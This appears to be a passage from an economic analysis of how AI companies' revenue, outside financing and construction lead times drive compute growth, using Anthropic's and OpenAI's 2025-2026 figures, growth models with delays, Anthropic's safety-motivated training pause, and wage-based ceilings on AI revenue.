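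A chip shortage can make the revenue slope look too low in one year and too high in the next. Suppose a better model would have tripled a company's sales in a year, but the company had only enough chips to double them. With a rise of 14 ECI points, the calculation above would give 5% per point instead of 8%. If the missing chips arrived the following year, sales would rise even without a better model, and the calculation would attribute that rise to whatever ECI points the company gained in the meantime.

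OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, then was flat in the autumn. A shortage is a less likely explanation for this, because insiders say that customers did not increase their spending (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

The problem may get worse once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's compute. Epoch AI warns that both model progress and revenue could then slow. Revenue per ECI point might stay the same even if customers were eager to pay much more for better models.

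## Company accounts: how revenue and outside money become compute

OpenAI's figures illustrate how hard it is to tell cause from effect. In January 2026 its finance chief, Friar, published the company's run rate alongside its computing capacity in gigawatts (GW), a measure of the electrical power that data centres draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Year | Capacity | Run rate | Run rate per GW |
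|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

Friar believes revenue followed compute. But the last column would look the same if OpenAI had rented capacity in proportion to the revenue it expected, or if eager investors had paid for both the chips and the free service that attracted customers.

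A period in which revenue and compute grew at different rates would tell us more. Anthropic had one in 2026.

### Anthropic's reinvestment ratio

According to its stock-market prospectus, Anthropic had revenue of about $4.6 billion in 2025 and spent $7.33 billion on compute, a reinvestment ratio of 1.6. Outside money had to cover the difference and all other costs. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion for the year.

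By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its compute spending. It earned $16.956 billion in revenue that quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*) and spent $9.9 billion on compute (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

| Period | Revenue | Compute spending | Reinvestment ratio |
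|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | 1.6 |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 0.7 |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 0.48 |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 0.58 |

The first-quarter figures come from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

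Anthropic's ratio of compute spending to revenue fell because revenue grew much faster. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, revenue rose 12-fold while compute spending rose less than fivefold, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Anthropic's sales therefore did not simply follow its compute spending.

In the growth models, compute grows in proportion to revenue, but over this year 1% more revenue came with only about 0.63% more compute spending. If that were permanent, a loop whose gain would be 1.25 at a constant reinvestment ratio would instead have a gain of about 0.8, and would slow down.

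It is probably temporary, because Anthropic responded to the surge by ordering far more compute than it could use immediately. In December 2025 it had told investors it would spend $180 billion on rented servers by 2029. By September 2026 it had signed deals worth as much as $517 billion over about a decade, according to 龙, in *IPO前的军备竞赛*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The article says the direct trigger was the explosive growth of Claude Code and Cowork, another Claude product.

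The ratio's rise from 0.48 to 0.58 in the third quarter is also ambiguous. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its compute under short-term commitments, which cost it much more than its multi-year deals. If the premium was 50%, an illustrative figure, the quarter's total compute would have cost $8.2 billion at long-term prices, and the ratio would have been 0.49. The increase may mean that Anthropic paid more for each chip rather than putting a larger share of its revenue into growth. It expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper capacity as new data centres open.

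In future the ratio may understate how much cash goes into compute, because a company pays for a chip when it buys it but spreads the expense over several years in its accounts. Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, but *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes a new approach in which Anthropic sometimes buys the chips for data centres that others operate.

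Over a longer period, compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to You (2026) in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic started from only $433 million in 2023. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, fourfold growth in spending buys about 5.2 times as much compute. Both companies' compute is growing faster than the supply of AI chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

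### Research and customers

Anthropic uses most of its compute for research and development. Less than a third of the $8.9 billion it spent in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, by the estimate in Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) puts the cost of serving tokens to customers at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the total. For 2025, Epoch AI made a similar division from figures that had reached the press:

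| | 2025 (estimate) | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Compute for serving customers | $2.7 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Compute for research and development | $4.1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of serving compute | $1.70 | $6.80 |
| Research compute per dollar of revenue | $0.91 | $0.40 |

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of serving compute quadrupled. It would have stayed flat if the company had grown only by running more copies of the same model at the same price and cost. Part of the rise came from efficiency. Epoch AI finds that the industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could run about 1.8 times as many agents. Cheaper chips account for a little more. The rest may come from customers paying more for better models or from chips sitting idle less often,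 though the two columns may also count costs differently.

Anthropic's serving cost also gives a rough estimate of the quantity channel. Under the pricing rule from the growth models, a serving cost of about 15% of revenue implies a demand elasticity of about 1.2, so doubling the quantity sold would raise revenue by only 11%. That elasticity is close to the short-run estimates by Demirer and colleagues, but the true value is higher if a compute shortage kept Anthropic from selling as much as it wanted.

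Even in a shortage, Anthropic could have moved chips from research to serving customers. It kept most of them on research, presumably because it expected better models to be worth more than extra sales. OpenAI had the same choice, which complicates Friar's claim that it needed more compute to win customers faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, mostly on work other than final training runs. Some of that compute could have served customers, but OpenAI would then have run fewer experiments.

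Final training runs therefore cost very little relative to revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 40 cents on research compute per dollar of revenue. If final runs took a tenth of that, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they cost about four cents per dollar of revenue. If a company gave up other experiments, it could make its next run several times larger without earning more. Over a year or two, revenue limits training less tightly than the simple loop suggests.

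### Borrowing against future revenue

In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion in debt financing for the plan. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for chips. A company set up for this one deal borrows the money, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, a group led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, with Blackstone and several global banks. They release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the amount they have at risk is never much more than the value of the chips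 they could seize.

Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, guarantees most of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. It then covers any remaining losses on the guaranteed debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | yes |
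| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

The gap of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B comes to $660 million a year on the $24 billion. Broadcom's guarantee explains only part of this gap, because A2 lenders are also repaid first.

Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for data centres at five sites, with room for 1.43 GW of equipment. At each site, a project company borrows the money and builds the data centre. The cloud company Fluidstack rents it and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers some of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The $3.2 billion borrowed for one site, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75% interest despite Google's support. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are charging a higher rate because construction could be delayed and Google's support is limited.

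Lenders provided this money far ahead of Anthropic's revenue. By a rough calculation, repaying $34.5 billion in five equal yearly payments at about 6% interest would cost Anthropic $8.2 billion a year. That is almost its entire run rate at the start of 2026, but about a tenth of Sacra's estimate of the run rate in October.

The lenders are also relying on each gigawatt to earn more than it used to. On these terms, financing the chips and building for one gigawatt costs about $9.8 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue run rate in 2025 was only slightly higher, at about $10.5 billion per gigawatt, and that money also had to pay for electricity and staff. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a new gigawatt should earn more if there are customers for the extra work.

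Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to slow compute growth. Dina reports that Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to an even larger deal in October, funding a $63 billion chip lease to Anthropic, and that Broadcom again promised to absorb losses.

It is less clear how much this method can finance, because only 13% of the first chip deal had no guarantee. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their scheme to support more than 20 GW by 2028. On the terms of the first deal, that would take roughly $700 billion of debt, and Broadcom could owe nearly $600 billion if the borrowers defaulted early. Lenders would probably doubt that one company could pay that much, so they would have to take on more of the risk or lend less.

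### Does revenue or expectation drive compute?

In the simplest account, customers pay and the company then orders more chips. Anthropic fits this well in 2026. In the first half of the year, it took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it paid out, including capital spending. It had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic had therefore spent only about $10 billion more than customers had paid it over its whole history.

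Expectations of future sales explain earlier spending better. In 2025 Anthropic's compute bill was 1.6 times its revenue, and investors paid the difference because they expected those sales. The $50 billion plan was more than five times Anthropic's revenue run rate. OpenAI still depends on such expectations. It made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). In August OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, up from an earlier forecast of $665 billion.

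Investors' money can also help a company secure compute before it is spent, because a supplier is more willing to sign a ten-year contract with a company that has $131 billion in the bank. Anthropic's positive cash flow therefore does not prove that it could have reserved so much compute based on its sales alone.

The order of events suggests that expected revenue determines how much compute a company gets, and that actual revenue is the main thing that changes expectations. Anthropic's $180 billion plan came before the surge in sales and the much larger commitments came after it, so investors seem to have taken revenue into account. Past revenue can't have been all that counted, because lenders provided $34.5 billion to buy chips for a company with a run rate of $9 billion.

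Expectations can make compute respond very strongly to news. Imagine that lenders and suppliers offer compute in proportion to the revenue they expect in two years. For a company with a run rate of $80 billion, the result depends heavily on the growth they foresee:

| Expected growth per year | Expected run rate in two years | Compute on offer, compared with tripling |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | $720 billion | 100% |
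| 2× | $320 billion | 44% |
| 1.5× | $180 billion | 25% |
| none | $80 billion | 11% |

If expected growth falls from tripling to doubling, the compute on offer drops by more than half, even though revenue is still rising fast. Conversely, a run of good results can raise expected growth and temporarily push the elasticity of compute to revenue well above one. Measuring the loop gain during such a period would overestimate it, because expected growth cannot keep rising forever.

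### The loop in reverse

The commitments that let Anthropic grow would make a revenue shortfall dangerous. Its September draft prospectus listed $518 billion of compute commitments, most of which it could not cancel, according to Dina (2026) in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. By early November the total was $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. That excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

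MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due by the end of September 2027, and $447.5 billion, including that sum, by the end of 2030. Payments on the rest continue until 2045. Anthropic has to pay an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

| Average yearly revenue in that period | Compared with the October 2026 run rate | Committed payments divided by revenue |
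|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | half | 2.9 |
| $80 billion | the same | 1.45 |
| $200 billion | 2.5× | 0.58 |
| $400 billion | 5× | 0.29 |

To keep the payments at their third-quarter share of revenue, revenue has to average about 2.5 times its October level. At the 2024 or 2025 growth rate, it would reach that level in less than a year. But if revenue stopped growing, the payments would exceed it by $36 billion a year, and other cash costs at their third-quarter level would bring the gap to roughly $54 billion. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. That would cover the gap for less than three years. Anthropic also planned to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion, enough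 to cover about one more year.

Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments than Anthropic has. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, contracts for future sales came to only about $10.8 billion. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who agree to minimum payments over several years, which makes revenue more predictable but lowers its prices. The company expects its growth rate to fall over time.

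If a rival released a better model or started a price war, Anthropic's revenue would fall while most of its compute bill initially stayed the same. It could stop renewing short-term compute, which cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter. It could also leave its deal with SpaceX, which costs $1.25 billion a month and which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. But Tully counts $630 billion in seven major agreements, and 70% of that total is non-cancellable.

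If Anthropic lost customers, its compute would probably keep growing for a while, because chips it had already ordered would keep arriving. It might even have more compute to spare for research, since fewer customers would be using its models. But lenders would ask for higher interest or better guarantees, and Anthropic would place fewer new orders. Because data centres take a long time to build, the resulting shortage of compute might not affect new models for a year or more. Weaker models would then bring in less revenue, which would pay for still less compute.

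If Anthropic defaulted because demand for AI had collapsed, the guarantees would spread the trouble to other companies. Broadcom would have to find a new user or buyer for the chips when few companies wanted any. It would also be selling fewer new chips, so its income would fall just as it had to pay. Lenders would then have good reason to distrust similar guarantees for Anthropic's rivals.

A milder shortfall would do much less harm. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, values Anthropic at $1.42 trillion. He estimates that this could drop to $1.27 trillion if the company spends more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and its revenue doesn't keep up, according to MarketWatch. A fall of 11% would hardly stop Anthropic from raising money.

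OpenAI is more exposed to a loss of confidence because its revenue covers only about half its costs, and its run rate hardly grew between September and November 2026. But Friar says that its contracts have some flexibility and that it commits capital in stages as demand appears. OpenAI later said that technical and commercial milestones help decide when each project goes ahead. If OpenAI can really delay or cancel projects, it is less likely to face bills it cannot pay, but its compute would stop growing sooner in a slump. Anthropic's fixed contracts would keep its compute growing through a slump but make it more likely to run out of money.

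## Construction and supply records: how long each round takes

Suppliers need months or years to fill a chip order, so chips Anthropic had already ordered would keep arriving during a slump. The same delay slows the loop when business is good, because revenue earned today pays for compute that the company can use only later.

### Lead times, from renting chips to building factories

In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long an AI company has to wait for compute at different levels of investment:

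| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Pay for a new, cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

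The lead time rises by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, or about one year for each tenfold increase. Epoch AI applied this rule to OpenAI, which then had more than $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay this to about 2035.

Over that range, the wait for any one project grows by less than two years, but the date slips by about five years. The longer waits add up because Epoch AI assumes that investors want to see the returns on each expansion before they fund the next.

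Lenders didn't behave that way when they paid for Anthropic's chips and data centres before its revenue surged. Builders can also beat the usual lead times. xAI, now part of SpaceX, completed Colossus 1 in 122 days. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months, but still expects a slowdown.

### What builders finished by 2026

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to track the largest AI data centres. It measures their computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

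| Date | Largest data centre | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 (xAI) | 1.1 million |
| October 2027, planned | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million |
| January 2028, planned | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which amounts to 3.3-fold growth a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a doubling time of nine months for the period up to 2025. Epoch AI's estimates are too rough to prove that growth has sped up, but they show no sign of the slowdown Epoch AI predicted.

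Individual projects have also been faster than the 2025 table suggests. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That cost puts the largest sites at or above the spending level where the expected wait was two to three years, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that such sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but by June 2026 it expected it to take the record at the start of 2028.

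The companies' budgets have also been growing faster. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If its stock of compute tripled every year instead of growing 2.2-fold, it would reach a trillion dollars in 2029, before allowing for delays.

One gap between record-setting data centres does look like a lead-time problem. Epoch AI expects no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Even if Hyperion opens on time, the record size will have grown only about 2.2-fold a year since July 2026. But Colossus 2 was ahead of the trend when it took the record, so measuring growth from that point exaggerates the slowdown.

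We can also learn little about the longest lead times from the 2026 sites, because nobody had to build a new chip factory for them first. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* If the estimates of two years for an upgrade and four to five for a new factory are right, this spending will mostly affect supply from 2028 onwards.

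### How much a delay slows growth

A small change to the growth model shows the effect of waiting. Let τ (tau) be the lead time in years. The compute that arrives today then depends on the compute, and so the revenue, that the company had when it placed the order:

dK/dt = aK(t − τ)

The loop gain here is one, so growth settles at a constant rate. If that rate is g, the compute the company had τ years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(gτ), and so

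g = ae^(−gτ)

Let a be 1.5 per year, so without a delay the company would add compute at a yearly rate of 1.5 times what it has.

| Lead time | Yearly growth of compute |
|---|---|
| none | 4.5× |
| 6 months | 2.6× |
| 1 year | 2.1× |
| 2 years | 1.7× |
| 4.5 years | 1.4× |

With the one-year delay, the chips arriving now match the company's revenue from a year ago. A company growing 2.1-fold a year had less than half its present compute then, so it adds compute at a yearly rate of only 0.73 times what it has today.

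Delay also weakens the effect of extra money on growth. If investors double the company's spending, *a* rises from 1.5 to 3. With a one-year delay, this raises yearly growth from 2.1-fold to 2.9-fold, compared with a rise from 4.5-fold to 20-fold if there were no delay.

The effect is even larger when the loop gain is above one. In the earlier example with a gain of 1.2 and a = 1.1, compute grew 40,000-fold in four years and became infinite soon afterwards. If the same company has a lead time of one year and did not grow in the year before the start, its compute grows only about 17-fold in four years. Growth still speeds up, from 2.0-fold in the third year to 2.1-fold in the fourth, but compute can never become infinite, because each year's deliveries depend on the finite revenue of the year before. A loop with a gain above one can therefore accelerate so slowly that it looks almost exactly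 like steady exponential growth for several years.

### Ordering ahead of revenue

A company can avoid much of this slowdown by ordering for the revenue it expects when the chips arrive. With a perfect forecast, the delay disappears from the equation. With a one-year lead time and a = 1.5, a cautious forecast recovers part of the lost growth:

| Yearly growth the company plans for | Actual yearly growth of compute |
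|---|---|
| none | 2.1× |
| 2× | 2.9× |
| 3× | 3.6× |
| 4.5× | 4.5× |

Anthropic's $50 billion plan of November 2025 was an order of this kind. It also shortened the wait by using several developers. Epoch AI explains that each developer already had scarce inputs, such as a large power connection and permits, so work could go ahead at five sites at once.

Companies risk ordering too much compute. One that prepares for tenfold growth and gets threefold has more than three times the compute it needs, and has to pay for all of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in December 2025 that some companies were taking too much risk with such spending, and said in February 2026 that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some others. But Kim argues in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic was likely to suffer for having underestimated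 demand.

### The shortage of 2026

Anthropic had planned for roughly tenfold growth in 2026, about the same as the year before. In the first quarter, its revenue run rate more than tripled, from $9 billion to $30 billion. Tripling every quarter would mean about 80-fold growth in a year. Parekh reports in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth* that Amodei mentioned this figure at a company conference when he explained why Anthropic needed so much more compute.

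Tenfold growth in a year is only 1.8-fold growth per quarter. If Anthropic had bought exactly enough compute for its plan, by the end of March it would have had a little more than half of what it needed at the same prices and efficiency. Developers using AI models ran into usage limits and found third-party tools blocked, which they took as signs of a shortage. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30%, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause.

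New data centres could not have been ready in time, so Anthropic rented existing ones. Colossus 1 gave it about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had about 1.2 million at the end of 2025 (range 0.8 to 1.7 million), so Colossus 1 increased its compute by roughly a quarter. The deal, which also included part of Colossus 2, cost up to $15 billion a year, about twice what Anthropic had spent on all its compute in 2025. Renting can therefore cut a company's lead time to almost zero, even for an amount of compute that implies a wait of years in the 2025 table, provided that somebody else has already built the data centre and is willing to give it up.

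The industry as a whole does not have that option. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the number of tokens customers want was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply almost triples each year. The comparison is rough, because the demand figures cover models of unknown size, and small models use much less compute per token. A later Epoch AI estimate put growth in the capacity to run agents higher, at 4.6-fold a year.

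By autumn the pressure may have eased. The combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI grew by only about 7% a month from August to October, a rate of 2.3-fold a year, slower than the world's compute was growing. But Anthropic was still paying high prices for short-term compute in the third quarter, so it had not caught up with demand by then.

### Taking a larger share of the world's compute

Colossus 1 is an extreme case of how the leading companies have grown. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's total only tripled in 2025. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that OpenAI outpaced the total by taking a larger share of it, which cannot go on for long.

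At the end of 2025, the leading AI developers had plenty of room to increase their share of the world's AI compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents. The world had about 16 million in operation if chips take three months to install after their sale, or 12 million if they take six, so the two companies used 18–24% of the total. Even with Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI included, the leading developers probably used less than half. The rest ran open-weight models, image generators, social media recommendation systems and other applications.

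In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they have each year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year (4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33), so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five.

More recent figures leave less time. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023. If the world's total settles at that rate, the two companies' share grows by 60% a year:

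| Growth of world compute | Share reaches 40% | Share reaches 80% | Share reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | spring 2028 | autumn 2030 | summer 2031 |
| 2.5× a year | mid-2027 | late 2028 | spring 2029 |

The leaders' share of the world's AI compute would stop growing before it reached 100%, because Google and Meta own about a third of that compute and keep much of it for themselves. Both are also trying to catch up with the leaders.

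Chip sales could speed up again. Nvidia had not yet reported any revenue from Rubin, its new generation of chips, in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Those three months of shipments exceed OpenAI's entire compute at the end of 2025.

Once the leading companies can't increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. If that growth slowed from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, compute would add about 6 ECI points a year instead of 9, at 15 points per tenfold increase. Epoch AI points out that the world's stock of compute would keep growing for years even if spending on it stayed flat, and that chips would keep improving. Companies could also keep enlarging their training runs for a year or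 two by giving those runs a larger share of their compute.

### The cost of keeping up fourfold growth

The alternative is for the whole industry to build faster. Spending by the largest cloud companies, or "hyperscalers", has been growing by about 70% a year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecast that it would reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, though this figure includes leases and power contracts for later years and the upkeep of existing systems. Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

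With chips improving by 30% a year, a 70% rise in spending buys about 2.2 times as much new compute. Spending would have to triple each year for new compute to quadruple. It would then rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $9 trillion in 2029, nearly a tenth of the world's present output.

Epoch AI projected in June that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to use savings, borrow or find partners, as Anthropic did.

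### How long to train

After the chips arrive, the company still has to train a model on them. Epoch AI finds that training time for leading language models has grown about 40% a year since 2020. Longer runs, which need no extra chips, account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

This source of growth has a natural limit. A company that starts a run early can train for longer, but has to do so with older algorithms and chips. Suppose it wants the best possible model by a fixed date, trains for T years, and cannot change its methods or chips once the run has begun. If algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

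Te^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, which together make 4.05-fold. So g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, about 1.4, and the best length is about 8.6 months.

| Length of training run | Effective compute compared with the best run |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
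| 18 months | 70% |

Epoch AI expects training runs to reach this limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If training compute has been growing fivefold a year and runs stop getting longer, the same expansion in chips would increase compute only 3.6-fold a year. Companies could make up the difference by training on more chips at once, but construction lead times would then constrain them sooner.

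A six-month training run is nearly as good as one of the best length, so a company loses little by training for less time and releasing its model earlier. Faster research also favours shorter runs. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the best length would fall to between four and five months.

### Delays chosen for safety

In autumn 2026 Anthropic also began to slow down deliberately. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make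 up the trained model. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing capabilities to work such as alignment, and it paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The pause probably delays AI progress by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model in which it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the pause, so the later run can use better methods. At the rates of improvement used for training runs, a run starting six weeks later gets about 18% more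 effective compute for the same money.

Holding back a finished model is likely to cost more revenue than starting a training run late, because the company has already paid for the training and rivals keep improving in the meantime. On OpenRouter, the median leading version loses half its share of revenue in 12 weeks, mostly to rivals' newer models. At that rate, a six-week delay could reduce a model's share at launch by about a quarter, though the loss is probably smaller among large firms.

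Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training it. It can still sell the model during that time, so the rule slows the research loop rather than the revenue–compute loop. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers two weeks hopelessly inadequate (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). But a short wait that applies to every model can matter more than a longer one-time wait. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14 days throughout a period of rapid AI-driven research, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later than it otherwise would, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants governments to require, Lifland estimates a delay of about two months for AI research and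 three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

None of these measures slows the delivery of chips Anthropic has already ordered. A company that stopped training for a year would still receive new compute every month, and could begin its next run with several times as much compute as it had when it stopped.

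## Wage statistics: how high AI revenue can go before broad automation

In the long run, compute can keep growing only if customers pay for it. Wages set one limit on what they will pay. However good a model is, its developer can't earn more from replacing people than those people cost.

### From world output to a ceiling

Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses International Monetary Fund projections, puts world output at $123.6 trillion. Workers receive roughly half of output, so the world's wage bill is about $60 trillion a year. Software alone can't do all of that work. *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026) puts white-collar pay at about $30 trillion worldwide, including $9 trillion in the United States. These figures are broad and rounded, and white-collar jobs also include work that software can't do, such as site visits and face-to-face meetings.

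Revenue from replacing workers is then the product of four numbers:

revenue = wage bill × share of tasks AI could do × share of those tasks firms give it × price as a fraction of the wage

The shares weight tasks by what people earn for doing them. For example, $60 trillion × 30% × 20% × 25% gives $0.9 trillion a year. AI would reach the 30% share if it could do 60% of white-collar work and no other work.

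| Change to the illustration | Revenue |
|---|---|
| None | $0.9 trillion |
| AI can do 60% of tasks instead of 30% | $1.8 trillion |
| Firms give it 60% of those tasks instead of 20% | $2.7 trillion |
| The price is 5% of the wage instead of 25% | $0.18 trillion |
| All three changes | $1.1 trillion |

With all three changes, AI does 36% of the world's paid work instead of 6%, but revenue rises by only a fifth because the price falls so much. This combination is quite plausible, since low prices are one reason firms would adopt AI so widely.

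### How many triplings are left

The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was about $130 billion at the end of October 2026. The table shows how long that run rate would take to reach various ceilings if it tripled or doubled every year. All the percentages are illustrative.

| Ceiling | Tasks AI could do | Adopted | Price | Revenue | Years of tripling | Years of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
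| Low | 20% | 20% | 10% | $0.24 trillion | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Middle | 30% | 20% | 25% | $0.9 trillion | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| High | 50% | 60% | 50% | $9 trillion | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| All wages | 100% | 100% | 100% | $60 trillion | 5.6 | 8.9 |

If revenue keeps tripling every year, a tenfold error in the ceiling changes the date when revenue reaches it by only about two years. Revenue would reach even the high ceiling by the autumn of 2030. AI would then be doing 30% of all paid work, which would already be broad automation. The actual dates would be somewhat earlier because other developers also sell AI. If they earn as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, each date moves about seven months earlier.

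The low ceiling would cause trouble for Anthropic long before 2030. To keep its committed payments at their recent share of revenue, it needs to average about $200 billion a year in revenue from late 2027 through 2030, which is more than four-fifths of what the whole industry could earn from replacing workers under the low ceiling.

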